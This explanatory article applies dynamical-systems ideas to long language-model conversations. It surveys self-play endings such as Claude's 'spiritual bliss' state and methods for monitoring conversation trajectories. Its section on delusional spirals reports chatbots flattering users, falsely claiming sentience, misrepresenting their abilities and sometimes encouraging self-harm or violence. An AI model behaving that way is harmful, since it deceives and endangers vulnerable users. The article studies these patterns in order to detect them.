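# Detecting Attractors in Long Language Model Conversations with Dynamical Systems Tools

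## How a conversation can be treated as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is anything whose present state, together with a fixed rule, determines what can happen next, such as a pendulum, an insect population or the weather. Much of the theory concerns what such systems do in the long run, when they may come to rest, cycle, wander or jump from one pattern to another. A conversation with a large language model (a program trained to continue text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) fits the description fairly well, because the model's replies become part of what it reads next. Some long conversations settle into patterns that reinforce themselves, such as repetition or shared delusion. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts another, the "spiritual bliss" of two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other. Researchers have begun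 to use dynamical systems tools to describe these patterns, partly in the hope of spotting bad ones early.

### The feedback loop

A chat model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It reads all the text so far, called the context, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the context and runs the model again. When the reply is complete, the user's answer is added to the context too, and the next reply starts from everything so far. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Here, the state is the whole context. The model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) do not change during a chat, so in a plain chat the text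 is the only record of earlier turns.

Counted in turns instead of tokens, the loop is

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), noise(t))

The state x(t) is everything that determines what can happen next in the conversation. In practice, it is the text in the model's context after turn t. The outside input u(t) is usually the user's message. In experiments, a second model often takes the user's place. Researchers call this self-play when the two are copies of the same model and mixed-play when they are different models. One can then treat the second model's replies as u(t), or count both models as parts of F, which leaves a closed loop with no outside input.

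The noise is the random draw of each token, and a setting called temperature, T, controls its strength. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/T). Suppose there are only two candidates and one scores 2 higher than the other. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 2, 88% at T = 1, and 98% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, this probability approaches 100% and the loop becomes deterministic.

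*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) splits F into two steps. The model produces a text Y(t) from the visible context X(t), and a memory rule N then builds the next context, X(t+1) = N(X(t), Y(t)). The rule may append each output to the old context, replace the context with the output, or append the output with a speaker label, as chat software does. The same model can behave quite differently under each rule, so any attractor is a property of the model and the memory rule together.

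Researchers analyse measurements of the state rather than the state itself. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) uses the standard notation of control theory, in which a second equation gives the observed output as a function of the state plus measurement noise. For conversations, the measurement is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Ko and Geiping, for example, turned each reply in their experiments into 384 numbers. Researchers can instead record activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes text. This requires access to the running model, which customers of commercial chatbots do not normally have. The sequence of measured states, one per turn or step, is the conversation's trajectory.

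### Fixed points, cycles, basins and bifurcations

As a toy example, let x be how effusive the latest message is, from 0 (curt) to 1 (gushing), and suppose that every reply changes x to x²(3 − 2x). The formula comes from the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), and applying it to a conversation is only an illustration. A conversation that starts at 0.6 moves through 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 towards 1, while one that starts at 0.4 moves through 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 towards 0.

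A **fixed point** is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. The toy system has three, at 0, 0.5 and 1. In a real chat, the closest equivalent is two speakers sending each other the same farewell forever.

An **attractor** is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. In the toy model, 0 and 1 are both attractors. If an outsider lowers a gushing exchange to 0.7, the next values are 0.78, 0.88 and 0.96, moving back toward 1. The fixed point at 0.5 is not an attractor, because even a tiny disturbance moves the conversation toward 0 or 1.

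A **basin** is the set of starting states that lead to the same attractor. The Santa Fe Institute's entry for *basin of attraction* compares it to land where all surface water drains to one low point. Here every value of x between 0.5 and 1 is in the basin of the gushing state. The milder remark left x in that basin, but a remark cold enough to lower x to 0.3 moves it out, and the exchange ends up curt.

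A **limit cycle** is a closed loop of states that nearby trajectories approach. In a conversation, one speaker might apologise, the other reassure them, the first apologise for having needed reassurance, and so on. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured such a cycle by asking models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Given a sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection". On a scale where 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. The alternation persisted when the researchers rotated among four models or four wordings of the instruction.

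A **bifurcation** is a change in the set of attractors, or in their stability, when some setting passes a critical value. Suppose an instruction to be brief multiplies each new value in the toy model by a factor r, so that the rule becomes r·x²(3 − 2x). Any fixed point other than 0 must then satisfy 2x² − 3x + 1/r = 0, which has real solutions only if 9 − 8/r is at least zero, so r must be at least 8/9. At r = 0.9 the effusive attractor still exists, near x = 0.83. A small drop to r = 0.88 removes it, and every conversation then ends up curt.

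Farid treats temperature as the natural setting of this kind for real models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, coherent text appeared only in a narrow band of temperatures, with repetition below it and incoherence above. Instructions also matter, as Tacheny (2025) found in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* by running one model for 50 rounds under each of two prompts. The outputs settled down when the prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence each time, but kept changing without settling when it asked the model to summarise the sentence and then negate it. Swapping prompts is an abrupt change, though, and a bifurcation in the strict sense requires a setting that can be varied gradually.

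### Three uses of "attractor"

Much of the disagreement about attractors in conversations comes from the word itself.

In its strict sense, "attractor" has several mathematical definitions. *Attraction and Repulsion* defines an attracting set by three conditions. The rule must map the set onto itself, trajectories that start close enough to the set must stay close, and every trajectory that starts in some surrounding region must end up at the set. The conditions are independent of one another. For example, the notes give a rule on a circle that meets the third condition but not the second. Every trajectory eventually arrives at a single point, but those that start just past it travel all the way round the circle first. A conversation that behaved this way would always return to calm, but after the smallest lapse it would go through a long quarrel first.

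Mathematicians have not settled on one version. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several definitions, found them too restrictive, and proposed one that asks only where a positive share of starting points ends up, with no requirement of stability. For conversations the stability requirement is worth keeping, since a pattern that one stray remark can end hardly calls for an alarm. A strict claim about a conversation then needs evidence of three kinds:

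- **Many starting points.** Different openings, topics and random draws lead to the same set of states.
- **Return after disturbance.** Someone pushes the conversation a little way out, and it comes back.
- **A long enough run.** The definition concerns the limit of infinite time, so the observed run has to be long compared with the time the system takes to settle or to leave.

The word "attractor" does not imply a force. It "simply describes where typical orbits actually go", according to a footnote added to the lecture notes after biologists objected to the word.

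The operational use of "attractor" requires only that runs keep ending in the same region. Ko and Geiping staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and found that each model's final replies in self-play fell into a separate region. For selected models, they repeated the debates with three random seeds, and the runs ended in comparable places. They call these regions "attractor-like basins", explicitly by analogy. The results are evidence of where debates end, but they don't establish whether a debate pushed out of its region would return. "Attractor-like region" is the accurate term when no one has shown such a return.

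Kaplanski sets a more demanding operational test with four parts. The region where a run ends must be predictable from its earlier state, the run must linger in a region or revisit it more than a chance baseline would, the pattern must survive a change of embedding, and there must be re-entry, contraction or collapse. A pattern that passes three parts counts as attractor-like and one that passes all four as a strong attractor, so a pattern can be attractor-like even if the run never returns to a region after leaving it. Tacheny's definition is weaker still. It defines an attractor as the average position of any stretch of a single run in which successive texts stay similar. In the fluency experiment, the same 50 rounds gave five clusters with a tight threshold, two with a medium one and one with a loose one, so the number of clusters reflects the choice of threshold at least as much as the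 model.

In online discussion, people often use "attractor" loosely to mean any striking habit of a model. One reader of the LessWrong post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* asked whether a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been a human all along showed an attractor state or just a slip. The post's author replied that it had happened once, in a small number of runs. Another post, *mapping llm attractor states*, uses the word for something like the "parts" of a personality that a prompt might activate. Such observations are a good reason to run an experiment, but they satisfy none of the three requirements.

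(A separate literature uses the word for what happens inside a single pass through the model. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) proposes that successive layers pull prompts about the same concept towards the same internal region. Time there runs over layers and not over turns, so the result does not bear on where a conversation goes.)

### Where the strict theory stops fitting

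Even with the best data, a conversation does not meet the assumptions of the classical theorems, which typically require a smooth rule acting on a continuous space. Text is discrete, and as Tacheny points out, the loop itself runs on words, while the embedding is a projection made afterwards for measurement. There is therefore no natural way to measure the size of a disturbance. For example, adding the word "not" changes one token but may reverse the conversation's direction.

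Treating the context as the state is also difficult because the context grows. Farid notes that a chain whose state is the entire transcript never returns to an earlier state, so any claim about loops or attractors must refer to a reduced view of the transcript, such as the most recent text. Many systems limit this growth by cutting old text, but then a conversation can appear to recover from a disturbance only because the disturbance has been cut. In Kaplanski's main experiments, the software kept only the last 12,000 characters, and an inserted passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps.

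Because a language model samples its output randomly, a starting point can have some probability of reaching each of several attractors instead of belonging to a single basin. Kaplanski ran pairs of undisturbed loops from the same start and found that about 35% of the pairs ended in different regions through sampling alone. This rate is the stochastic floor, and the rate of divergence after a disturbance has to exceed it to show that the disturbance redirected conversations. Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, had already argued that attractors need a separate definition for systems under small random disturbances.

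When a language model samples at a temperature above zero, without a filter that removes unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of appearing. Given enough time, a chat with a bounded context could therefore leave any pattern. Strictly speaking, an apparent attractor is then a metastable state, which holds trajectories for a very long time but not forever. Farid measured escape from repetition loops in GPT-2 at low temperature and found that the chance of leaving during one cycle fell roughly exponentially with the gap in score between the repeated token and its best competitor, divided by the temperature. A loop that would take a million turns to leave can be treated as an attractor in practice, but one that takes forty cannot. The runs described so far lasted 15, 20, 30 or 50 steps, which may be too short to tell the two apart.

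The last difficulty is that a human user can change during the conversation. In self-play, the second model is a fixed program, so the conversation is a rule applied repeatedly. A person can get bored, or take a break and return with a different opinion after talking to a friend. The chat may also change the person's beliefs, which affect the next message but don't appear in the transcript. Self-play is therefore the cleanest setting for these tools, but applying its results to human conversations requires separate evidence.

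So the theory supplies a vocabulary and a set of measurements, without the guarantees that come with them in physics.

### Self-reinforcing is not the same as harmful

A pattern reinforces itself when its presence in the context makes more of it likely. Wang and colleagues saw this when a model paraphrased text repeatedly. From round to round, the model became more certain of its next version, and the alternatives it generated grew more alike. This made the output a little dull but did no harm. A tutoring session that keeps returning to the exercise after each digression is also self-reinforcing, and most of its value comes from that stability. Other fields take for granted that a stable state can be desirable. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues discuss power grids and the Amazon rainforest as systems with several stable states,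 where the concern is whether the system stays in the desirable one.

Judging whether a conversation is harmful requires a standard from outside the dynamics. Kaplanski makes this point about false statements, noting that distances between embeddings show whether a loop has settled but not whether its content is true, so "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination". A single reply with dangerous instructions can also do damage in a conversation that never settles, and tests for attractors are not designed to detect it.

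These tools can therefore serve as a monitor only if measurements of a conversation's path, taken while the conversation is running, can reveal a self-reinforcing pattern before it does harm, without flagging every conversation that is merely steady.

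## What long conversations have been seen to settle into

The best-known pattern comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report released with the model in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. The copies often used Sanskrit words and strings of emoji, and some turns contained only blank space or a stage direction such as "[Silence]". Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

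Anthropic wrote only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual phase. Its figure of 90–100% refers to talk about consciousness, so the forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* is wrong to give about 100% for the spiritual phase. Anthropic's counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns are consistent with this distinction. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, whereas the folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5% of them and a spiral emoji in 16.5%. The average of 15 spirals per transcript is misleading, because a single transcript contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total.

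Stronger evidence comes from automated safety tests in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model went from planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing to writing about a gateless gate and a pathless path. The starting points were very different, but Anthropic doesn't report trying to push a blissful conversation off course, so we can still only call this an attractor-like region.

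The bliss state also arises partly because the software keeps prompting the models for another turn after they have said goodbye. When the researchers let the models end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns. These shorter conversations had the same philosophy and gratitude, but they usually ended normally before any mysticism or silence.

### Later models, different endings

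Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, each opening with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50% of conversations), Opus 4.6 the performative side of the exchange (46%), and Mythos Preview its uncertainty about its own experience (50%).

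*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of these results, gives consciousness a share of only about 35% for Opus 4. This could be consistent with the 90–100% in the earlier card, since a conversation can explore consciousness early without the subject dominating it. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the rule used to code conversations.

The endings changed even more than the topics. The bliss pattern, which Anthropic now described as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of the two copies' inability to end the conversation. In one of them, the copies wrote a sonnet together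 and then kept granting each other the last word.

A detector built on vocabulary would have become unreliable as new models came out. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 used 0.2, and Mythos Preview used 37. The endings are alike in form. Some conversations began with a small task the models had invented for themselves, but this structure faded within a few turns, and the models then either tried to leave or fell into a loop.

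Something similar happens without a second model. When Anthropic's testers sent Mythos Preview the single word "hi" over and over, its replies were confused for roughly seven turns. Then the model settled on some playful routine, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, frequently towards a climax at a round number. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The arc was fairly consistent, but the stories were different each time, so a monitor that compared only subject matter would have found little in common between the conversations.

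Anthropic has released several models since. Writing about the newest in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) said that the model welfare assessment "contained few surprises". The bliss findings first appeared in such an assessment, so this weakly suggests that nothing equally strange has turned up. The endings changed so much between the generations above that a new model's conversations may not end as its predecessor's did.

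### Beyond Claude

The February 2026 LessWrong experiments in which a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to be human also included many other models. Each model talked to itself for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts, and most of the well-known commercial models had their own recognisable ending. GPT-5.2 drifted into designing systems, with rules, version numbers and protocols. Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into word salad about god-quarks and big bangs. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

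The author then tried to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual ending with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that explicitly forbade the behaviour. The chat began normally, but by turn 22 the model had produced a branching decision system. In three runs under the same ban, the model was asked to talk about climbing. It stayed on that topic but returned to its usual style, and by the late turns it was diagnosing chains of failure on the wall much as it would debug software.

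Mixed pairs behaved differently. Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it and performed a rite. Claude then pointed out that they were probably in a loop, but Grok carried on, and the exchange still ended in near silence. When one model played a human user, Grok's messages filled with fantasy football and beer recipes, while Claude kept trying new ways to leave the conversation, such as closing the tab.

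One reader compressed the transcript files as a crude test of repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. Most of the files from leading commercial models shrank to about a tenth of their size. Files from the most repetitive model shrank to less than a fiftieth, and those from mixed pairs to between a quarter and a third. The ratios also depend on file length, so their exact values mean little, but the ranking matches how repetitive the transcripts look.

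The most informative runs used Olmo, an open model with public snapshots from different stages of training. Early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example dialogues, Olmo kept producing safety-policy bullet points with ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000 of that stage, every run ended in an exact cycle of two messages. Training on preferences between answers brought back some variety, including programming tutorials and fantasy stories. The early steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers, produced the richest conversations, about physics and bioluminescent squid. By step 2,300, four runs in five ended in what the author called "pure zen". The finished model showed no single pattern except that it tended to say goodbye, in many different ways.

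These results are best treated as leads because each model had only five runs. The reader who doubted that the one-off claim to be human was an attractor also noticed that the reply began with a marker that normally opens the user's turn, so the model may have been writing the user's turn by mistake. The conversation also hadn't settled. The next message ended with a question, and the exchange stopped only because it reached the 30-turn limit.

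Another LessWrong experiment used existing conversations instead of self-play. Its author gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and asked it after each one which part felt "most alive". Four different methods each found five clusters in the embeddings of the answers. A simple classifier predicted the cluster from the conversation alone with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But about a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography, which the author says explains the "sensual / embodied" cluster. A reader objected that the peculiar question might be producing the clusters, and suggested repeating the test with a very different one. The experiment also took only one measurement per conversation, so the data contain no trajectories and cannot show whether the conversations were settling into anything.

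### Explanations for the endings of self-play

Perhaps the simplest explanation is a small bias that each reply amplifies. Suppose every reply is 10% warmer than the message it answers. After 30 replies, the warmth has grown by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. If every second message instead comes from someone who makes the exchange 20% cooler, each pair of messages multiplies the warmth by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and after 15 pairs it has fallen to 15% of its starting level. If this explanation is right, self-play differs from other conversations because nobody cools the exchange, and each model's ending exaggerates its ordinary manner. This fits GPT-5.2's protocols well, and also Ko and Geiping's debates, in which each model ended up in its own region.

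This explanation fits less well with the 13% of safety tests that ended in bliss, because an auditor pursuing a harmful goal does little to mirror the model. A user who only types "hi" doesn't mirror it much either. But the model's own earlier replies remain in its context, so it can still amplify its own bias. Researchers could test this by rewriting those replies in a flat style before each new turn. If the earlier replies reinforce the bias, the drift should slow down or stop.

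Another explanation is falling entropy, where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Once a phrase appears in the text, it tends to become more likely to appear again. One reader of the LessWrong experiments fed a very small model, SmolLM-135M, its own output for 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. With only the last 64 tokens in context, the model kept falling into loops and leaving them. With 128, entropy stayed at an intermediate level for about 45,000 steps before it dropped. With 256, it fell almost to zero within 15,000 steps and never recovered. So a model can collapse without a conversation partner, and a longer context can make the collapse more permanent. But falling entropy doesn't explain why one model's loop is about gratitude and another's is about engineering. It also fits Mythos Preview poorly, since that model's circular goodbyes often remained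 coherent to the end.

One hypothesis from the LessWrong experiments is that models return to pretraining patterns. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, and only later learns to act as an assistant. Thirty turns of conversation with itself may be so unlike its assistant training that this training stops having much effect. If so, a chat model's endings should resemble those of the same model before assistant training, and should change little from one snapshot to the next. Olmo's earliest snapshots do look like a stuck raw text predictor. But the zen endings became common late in reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training created them rather than failed to suppress them.

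These explanations can all be partly true, since entropy may determine whether a conversation narrows while bias determines what it narrows to. An experiment could separate them by changing one thing at a time. If falling entropy is the main cause, changing the temperature or context length should greatly alter when the collapse comes, but not its theme. If bias is the main cause, fine-tuning the model towards a different manner should change the theme. If the cause is a return to pretraining, the untuned model should continue from turn 30 in much the same way as the tuned one.

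None of this shows that models prefer the states their conversations settle into. One reader compared the models to a person who finishes the bowl of potato chips in front of them even though, on reflection, they are full.

### Conversations with people

Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o show how little self-play from a neutral start can reveal about human conversations. One reader of the LessWrong experiments ran about 30 conversations between copies of it, and most ended in bullet points about some technology. Another reader connected GPT-4o to a "spiral persona", a mystical character that emerges in some users' long chats. Without being told to play a part, GPT-4o joined in with talk of stillness, recursion and sanctuary. This reader found such personas very hard to produce in a test, but once one was present, conversations reliably ended this way. A region that conversations reach easily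 with one kind of partner may therefore rarely appear with another.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of delusional conversations. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages and the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations accounts for most of the messages.

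The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, each for something that a user or a chatbot might do in a single message, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated every message on every relevant code from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A message matched most codes if it scored at least 7, but the most serious codes required at least 9. On a sample of 560 ratings, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the human raters. Agreement varied a lot between codes, and kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance, for the code that covers chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

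By this coding, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The paper puts sycophancy overall at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Nine users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed AI sentience at length. All 19 users expressed some bond with the chatbot. The paper also gives two figures for how many expressed romantic interest, all 19 in one passage and 15 in another.

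Two of the researchers checked by hand every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart. The figure in the results section is 17%, which is probably a mistake, because 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

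In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated it as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience. But users expressed fewer than half as many delusions as usual just after a romantic message. Moore and colleagues noticed two groups of users, one in romantic relationships with the chatbot and the other making fantastical discoveries with it as a friend, so there may be at least two patterns for a detector to learn.

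These ratios could arise without a feedback loop. Suppose 20 users write equally often, and only two of them ever send romantic messages. With those two, the chatbot says something romantic in half of all three-message stretches, whatever the user has just written, and it never does with the other 18. Its rate is then 5% overall and 50% after a romantic message from a user, a tenfold increase even though no message has influenced the next. To show reinforcement, a study would have to compare messages from the same user's conversations at the same stage of the relationship, and find that the user's and chatbot's messages influence each other.

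The finding on engagement has a similar weakness. Messages with romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, and claims of sentience by the chatbot predicted that it would be more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues accounted for each message's relative position in its conversation. But at a given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. Halfway through a conversation of 200 messages, for example, there are always 100 left. The result therefore shows only that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. The researchers acknowledge that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it.

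Chat logs alone can't show whether chatbots cause delusional spirals. The study deliberately excluded people whose logs showed no sign of delusion, so it has no comparison group, and a 70% sycophancy rate might be normal for the same chatbot in ordinary tasks, such as helping with a cover letter. The researchers had no diagnoses, and the logs often cover only part of a person's history with chatbots. A user may have been becoming ill before the first message, or may have stopped sleeping halfway through. Moore told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

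In the logs, some harmful patterns outlasted the conversation they began in. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it until the chatbot wrote that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Others used coded phrases to check that a new session was still "their" chatbot. Each new conversation starts with an almost empty context, but these users restored the old state by hand. Because the median conversation had 14 messages, a monitor that restarts with each conversation could miss most of the pattern's development.

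## Turning a transcript into a measurable path

To treat a conversation as a trajectory, researchers must first replace each turn with numbers. The quantity they record is called the observable. They have used four kinds: word statistics, embeddings, scores from a second model acting as a judge, and the model's own activations. Whether a conversation appears to have settled can depend on which observable they use.

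Suppose a user keeps complaining of pain, and a chatbot gives these four replies over the course of the conversation:

| Turn | Reply | Words shared with the previous reply | Tablets a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Take 2 tablets a day with food | – | 2 |
| 2 | Take 4 tablets a day with food | 6 of 7 | 4 |
| 3 | Take 8 tablets a day with food | 6 of 7 | 8 |
| 4 | Take 16 tablets a day with food | 6 of 7 | 16 |

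The simplest embedding is a list with a 1 for every word the reply contains and a 0 for every other word. The usual measure of closeness between two such lists is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when two replies contain the same words and 0 when they share none. Here it is 6/(√7 × √7), or 0.86, for every pair of replies, including the first and the last. The conversation therefore appears settled by this measure, even though the number of tablets doubles at every turn.

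### Word statistics

Word statistics require only the transcript and very little computation. A common one is entropy, H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the fraction of words in a reply that are w. A reply of eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits, while a reply that repeats two words four times each has 1 bit. But the two-word reply "Goodbye, friend" also has 1 bit, so entropy can fall just because replies get shorter. Comparing passages of equal length avoids this problem.

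Ko and Geiping tracked entropy in their debates, along with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words two texts share in the same order. Entropy fell steadily. The overlap between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. The similarity of the embeddings stayed flat or fell. Ko and Geiping conclude that the models kept expressing different content in a shrinking vocabulary. That may be right, but the similarity could also have stayed flat because it was already high at the start and had little room to rise.

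The main weakness of word statistics is that they miss paraphrased repetition. Two speakers can repeat the same ideas for 20 turns in different words, as the copies of Mythos Preview might while discussing why they couldn't stop talking.

### Embeddings

Embeddings are meant to solve the paraphrase problem. Computing them requires the transcript and an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). Small encoders run on an ordinary computer. The hard part is making several choices that affect the shape of the path.

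**How much text to embed.** Kaplanski compared three windows: a single reply of 600 characters, the last three outputs joined together, and the last 4,000 characters of the context. They gave somewhat different results because they cover different amounts of history. Longer windows make any conversation appear to change more slowly because consecutive windows overlap more. If successive replies have nothing in common and a window's embedding is the average of its replies' embeddings, two consecutive three-reply windows still have a similarity of 2/3 because they share two replies.

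A long window also lags behind the conversation. Just after Kaplanski inserted a passage into a loop, the 4,000-character window consisted mostly of that passage, so the loop's apparent jump to another region largely reflected the inserted text. This explained about half of one anomaly in the results. Using single replies avoids the delay, but if one speaker keeps apologising and the other keeps reassuring, the path jumps back and forth at every turn even though the conversation isn't changing. Comparing each speaker only with their own earlier replies removes these jumps.

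**Removing the topic.** A debate about school uniforms and one about tuition fees may both end in mutual praise, yet their embeddings stay far apart because the subjects differ. Ko and Geiping therefore centre the embeddings by topic:

x(i) = e(i) − average of e(j) over all replies j on the same topic

In a simplified embedding with just two numbers, the first for topic and the second for praise, the uniforms debate might go from (10, 0) to (10, 4) and the tuition debate from (−10, 0) to (−10, 4). They end 20 units apart. Centring subtracts each topic's average, (10, 2) for uniforms and (−10, 2) for tuition. Both debates then go from (0, −2) to (0, 2), so they end at the same point.

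Subtracting an average works well in an experiment where every model debates the same 20 topics. A live monitor has only one conversation to work with. It can't include later turns in the average, and the user may change topics, for example from tax returns to a divorce. The monitor could instead subtract an average from older conversations on a similar topic, but then the path depends on how well that topic matches.

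Researchers can't plot 384 dimensions directly, so they often use principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map.

Maps can be misleading about convergence. Between the first and last turns of Gemini Flash's debates with itself, the spread across topics fell by 40% in the full embedding, from 0.257 to 0.155, but rose almost sixfold on Ko and Geiping's map of the same debates, from 0.0033 to 0.0188. The two results can differ because the map contained only about 1% of the total spread at the start and 12% at the end. All eight models spread out on the map, but only five did in the full embedding. Ko and Geiping sensibly use the map for pictures and the full embedding for their main measurements.

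**Reading the similarity.** Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is near 0. Unrelated texts often have a higher similarity because many encoders place their vectors in a narrow cone. If a component shared by all texts makes up 70% of each vector's squared length, two otherwise unrelated texts have a similarity of about 0.7. The width of this cone differs between encoders. In *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces*, Tacheny (2026) found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

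Tacheny's remedy is to translate the cosine into a human rating. The method takes sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, computes the cosine of each pair, and fits a step function from cosine to rating that never decreases. The result, called calibrated similarity, has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with human judgement, only slightly above the raw cosine's 0.84. Because the function never decreases, it can't reverse the order of two pairs, so calibration won't correct an encoder that ranks the wrong pair as more similar.

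Tacheny also derives a threshold of about 0.65 for calibrated similarity (0.72 for the raw cosine). Of the pairs that people rated above 0.9, 95% reach it. This doesn't show that a pair above the threshold is probably similar, as Tacheny infers, because that also depends on how many dissimilar pairs pass. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs of turns say the same thing and that 20% of the other 90 also pass. Then about 9.5 true matches and 18 false ones pass, so only about a third of the pairs above the threshold are similar. False matches are likely to be common in a long conversation because its turns share a subject and a style.

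The calibrated values also depend on the ratings used to fit them. On two other collections of rated sentences, calibration reduced the error of the encoders with the worst crowding, but it increased the error of the encoder that Tacheny uses for loops, from 0.056 to 0.083 on one collection and from 0.031 to 0.124 on the other. Chat turns are much longer than the sentences in these collections, so anyone who wants a meaningful threshold for chat should probably collect ratings of pairs of turns.

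Tacheny uses these similarities to summarise a path by how close each text is to the previous one (local drift), how close it is to the first (global drift), and how far the most distant text in a stretch lies from the stretch's average (dispersion). If the encoder behaved like the word list, all three measures would show little movement in the replies about tablets.

### Scores from a judge model

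A judge model scores each turn according to written instructions, so changes in the scores need no further interpretation, unlike movement in an embedding. Ko and Geiping used an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. It rated agreement on five levels, from −1 for rejecting the previous turn outright to 1 for endorsing it. It rated flattery from 0 to 1, counting only praise of the partner or the conversation. Average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10.

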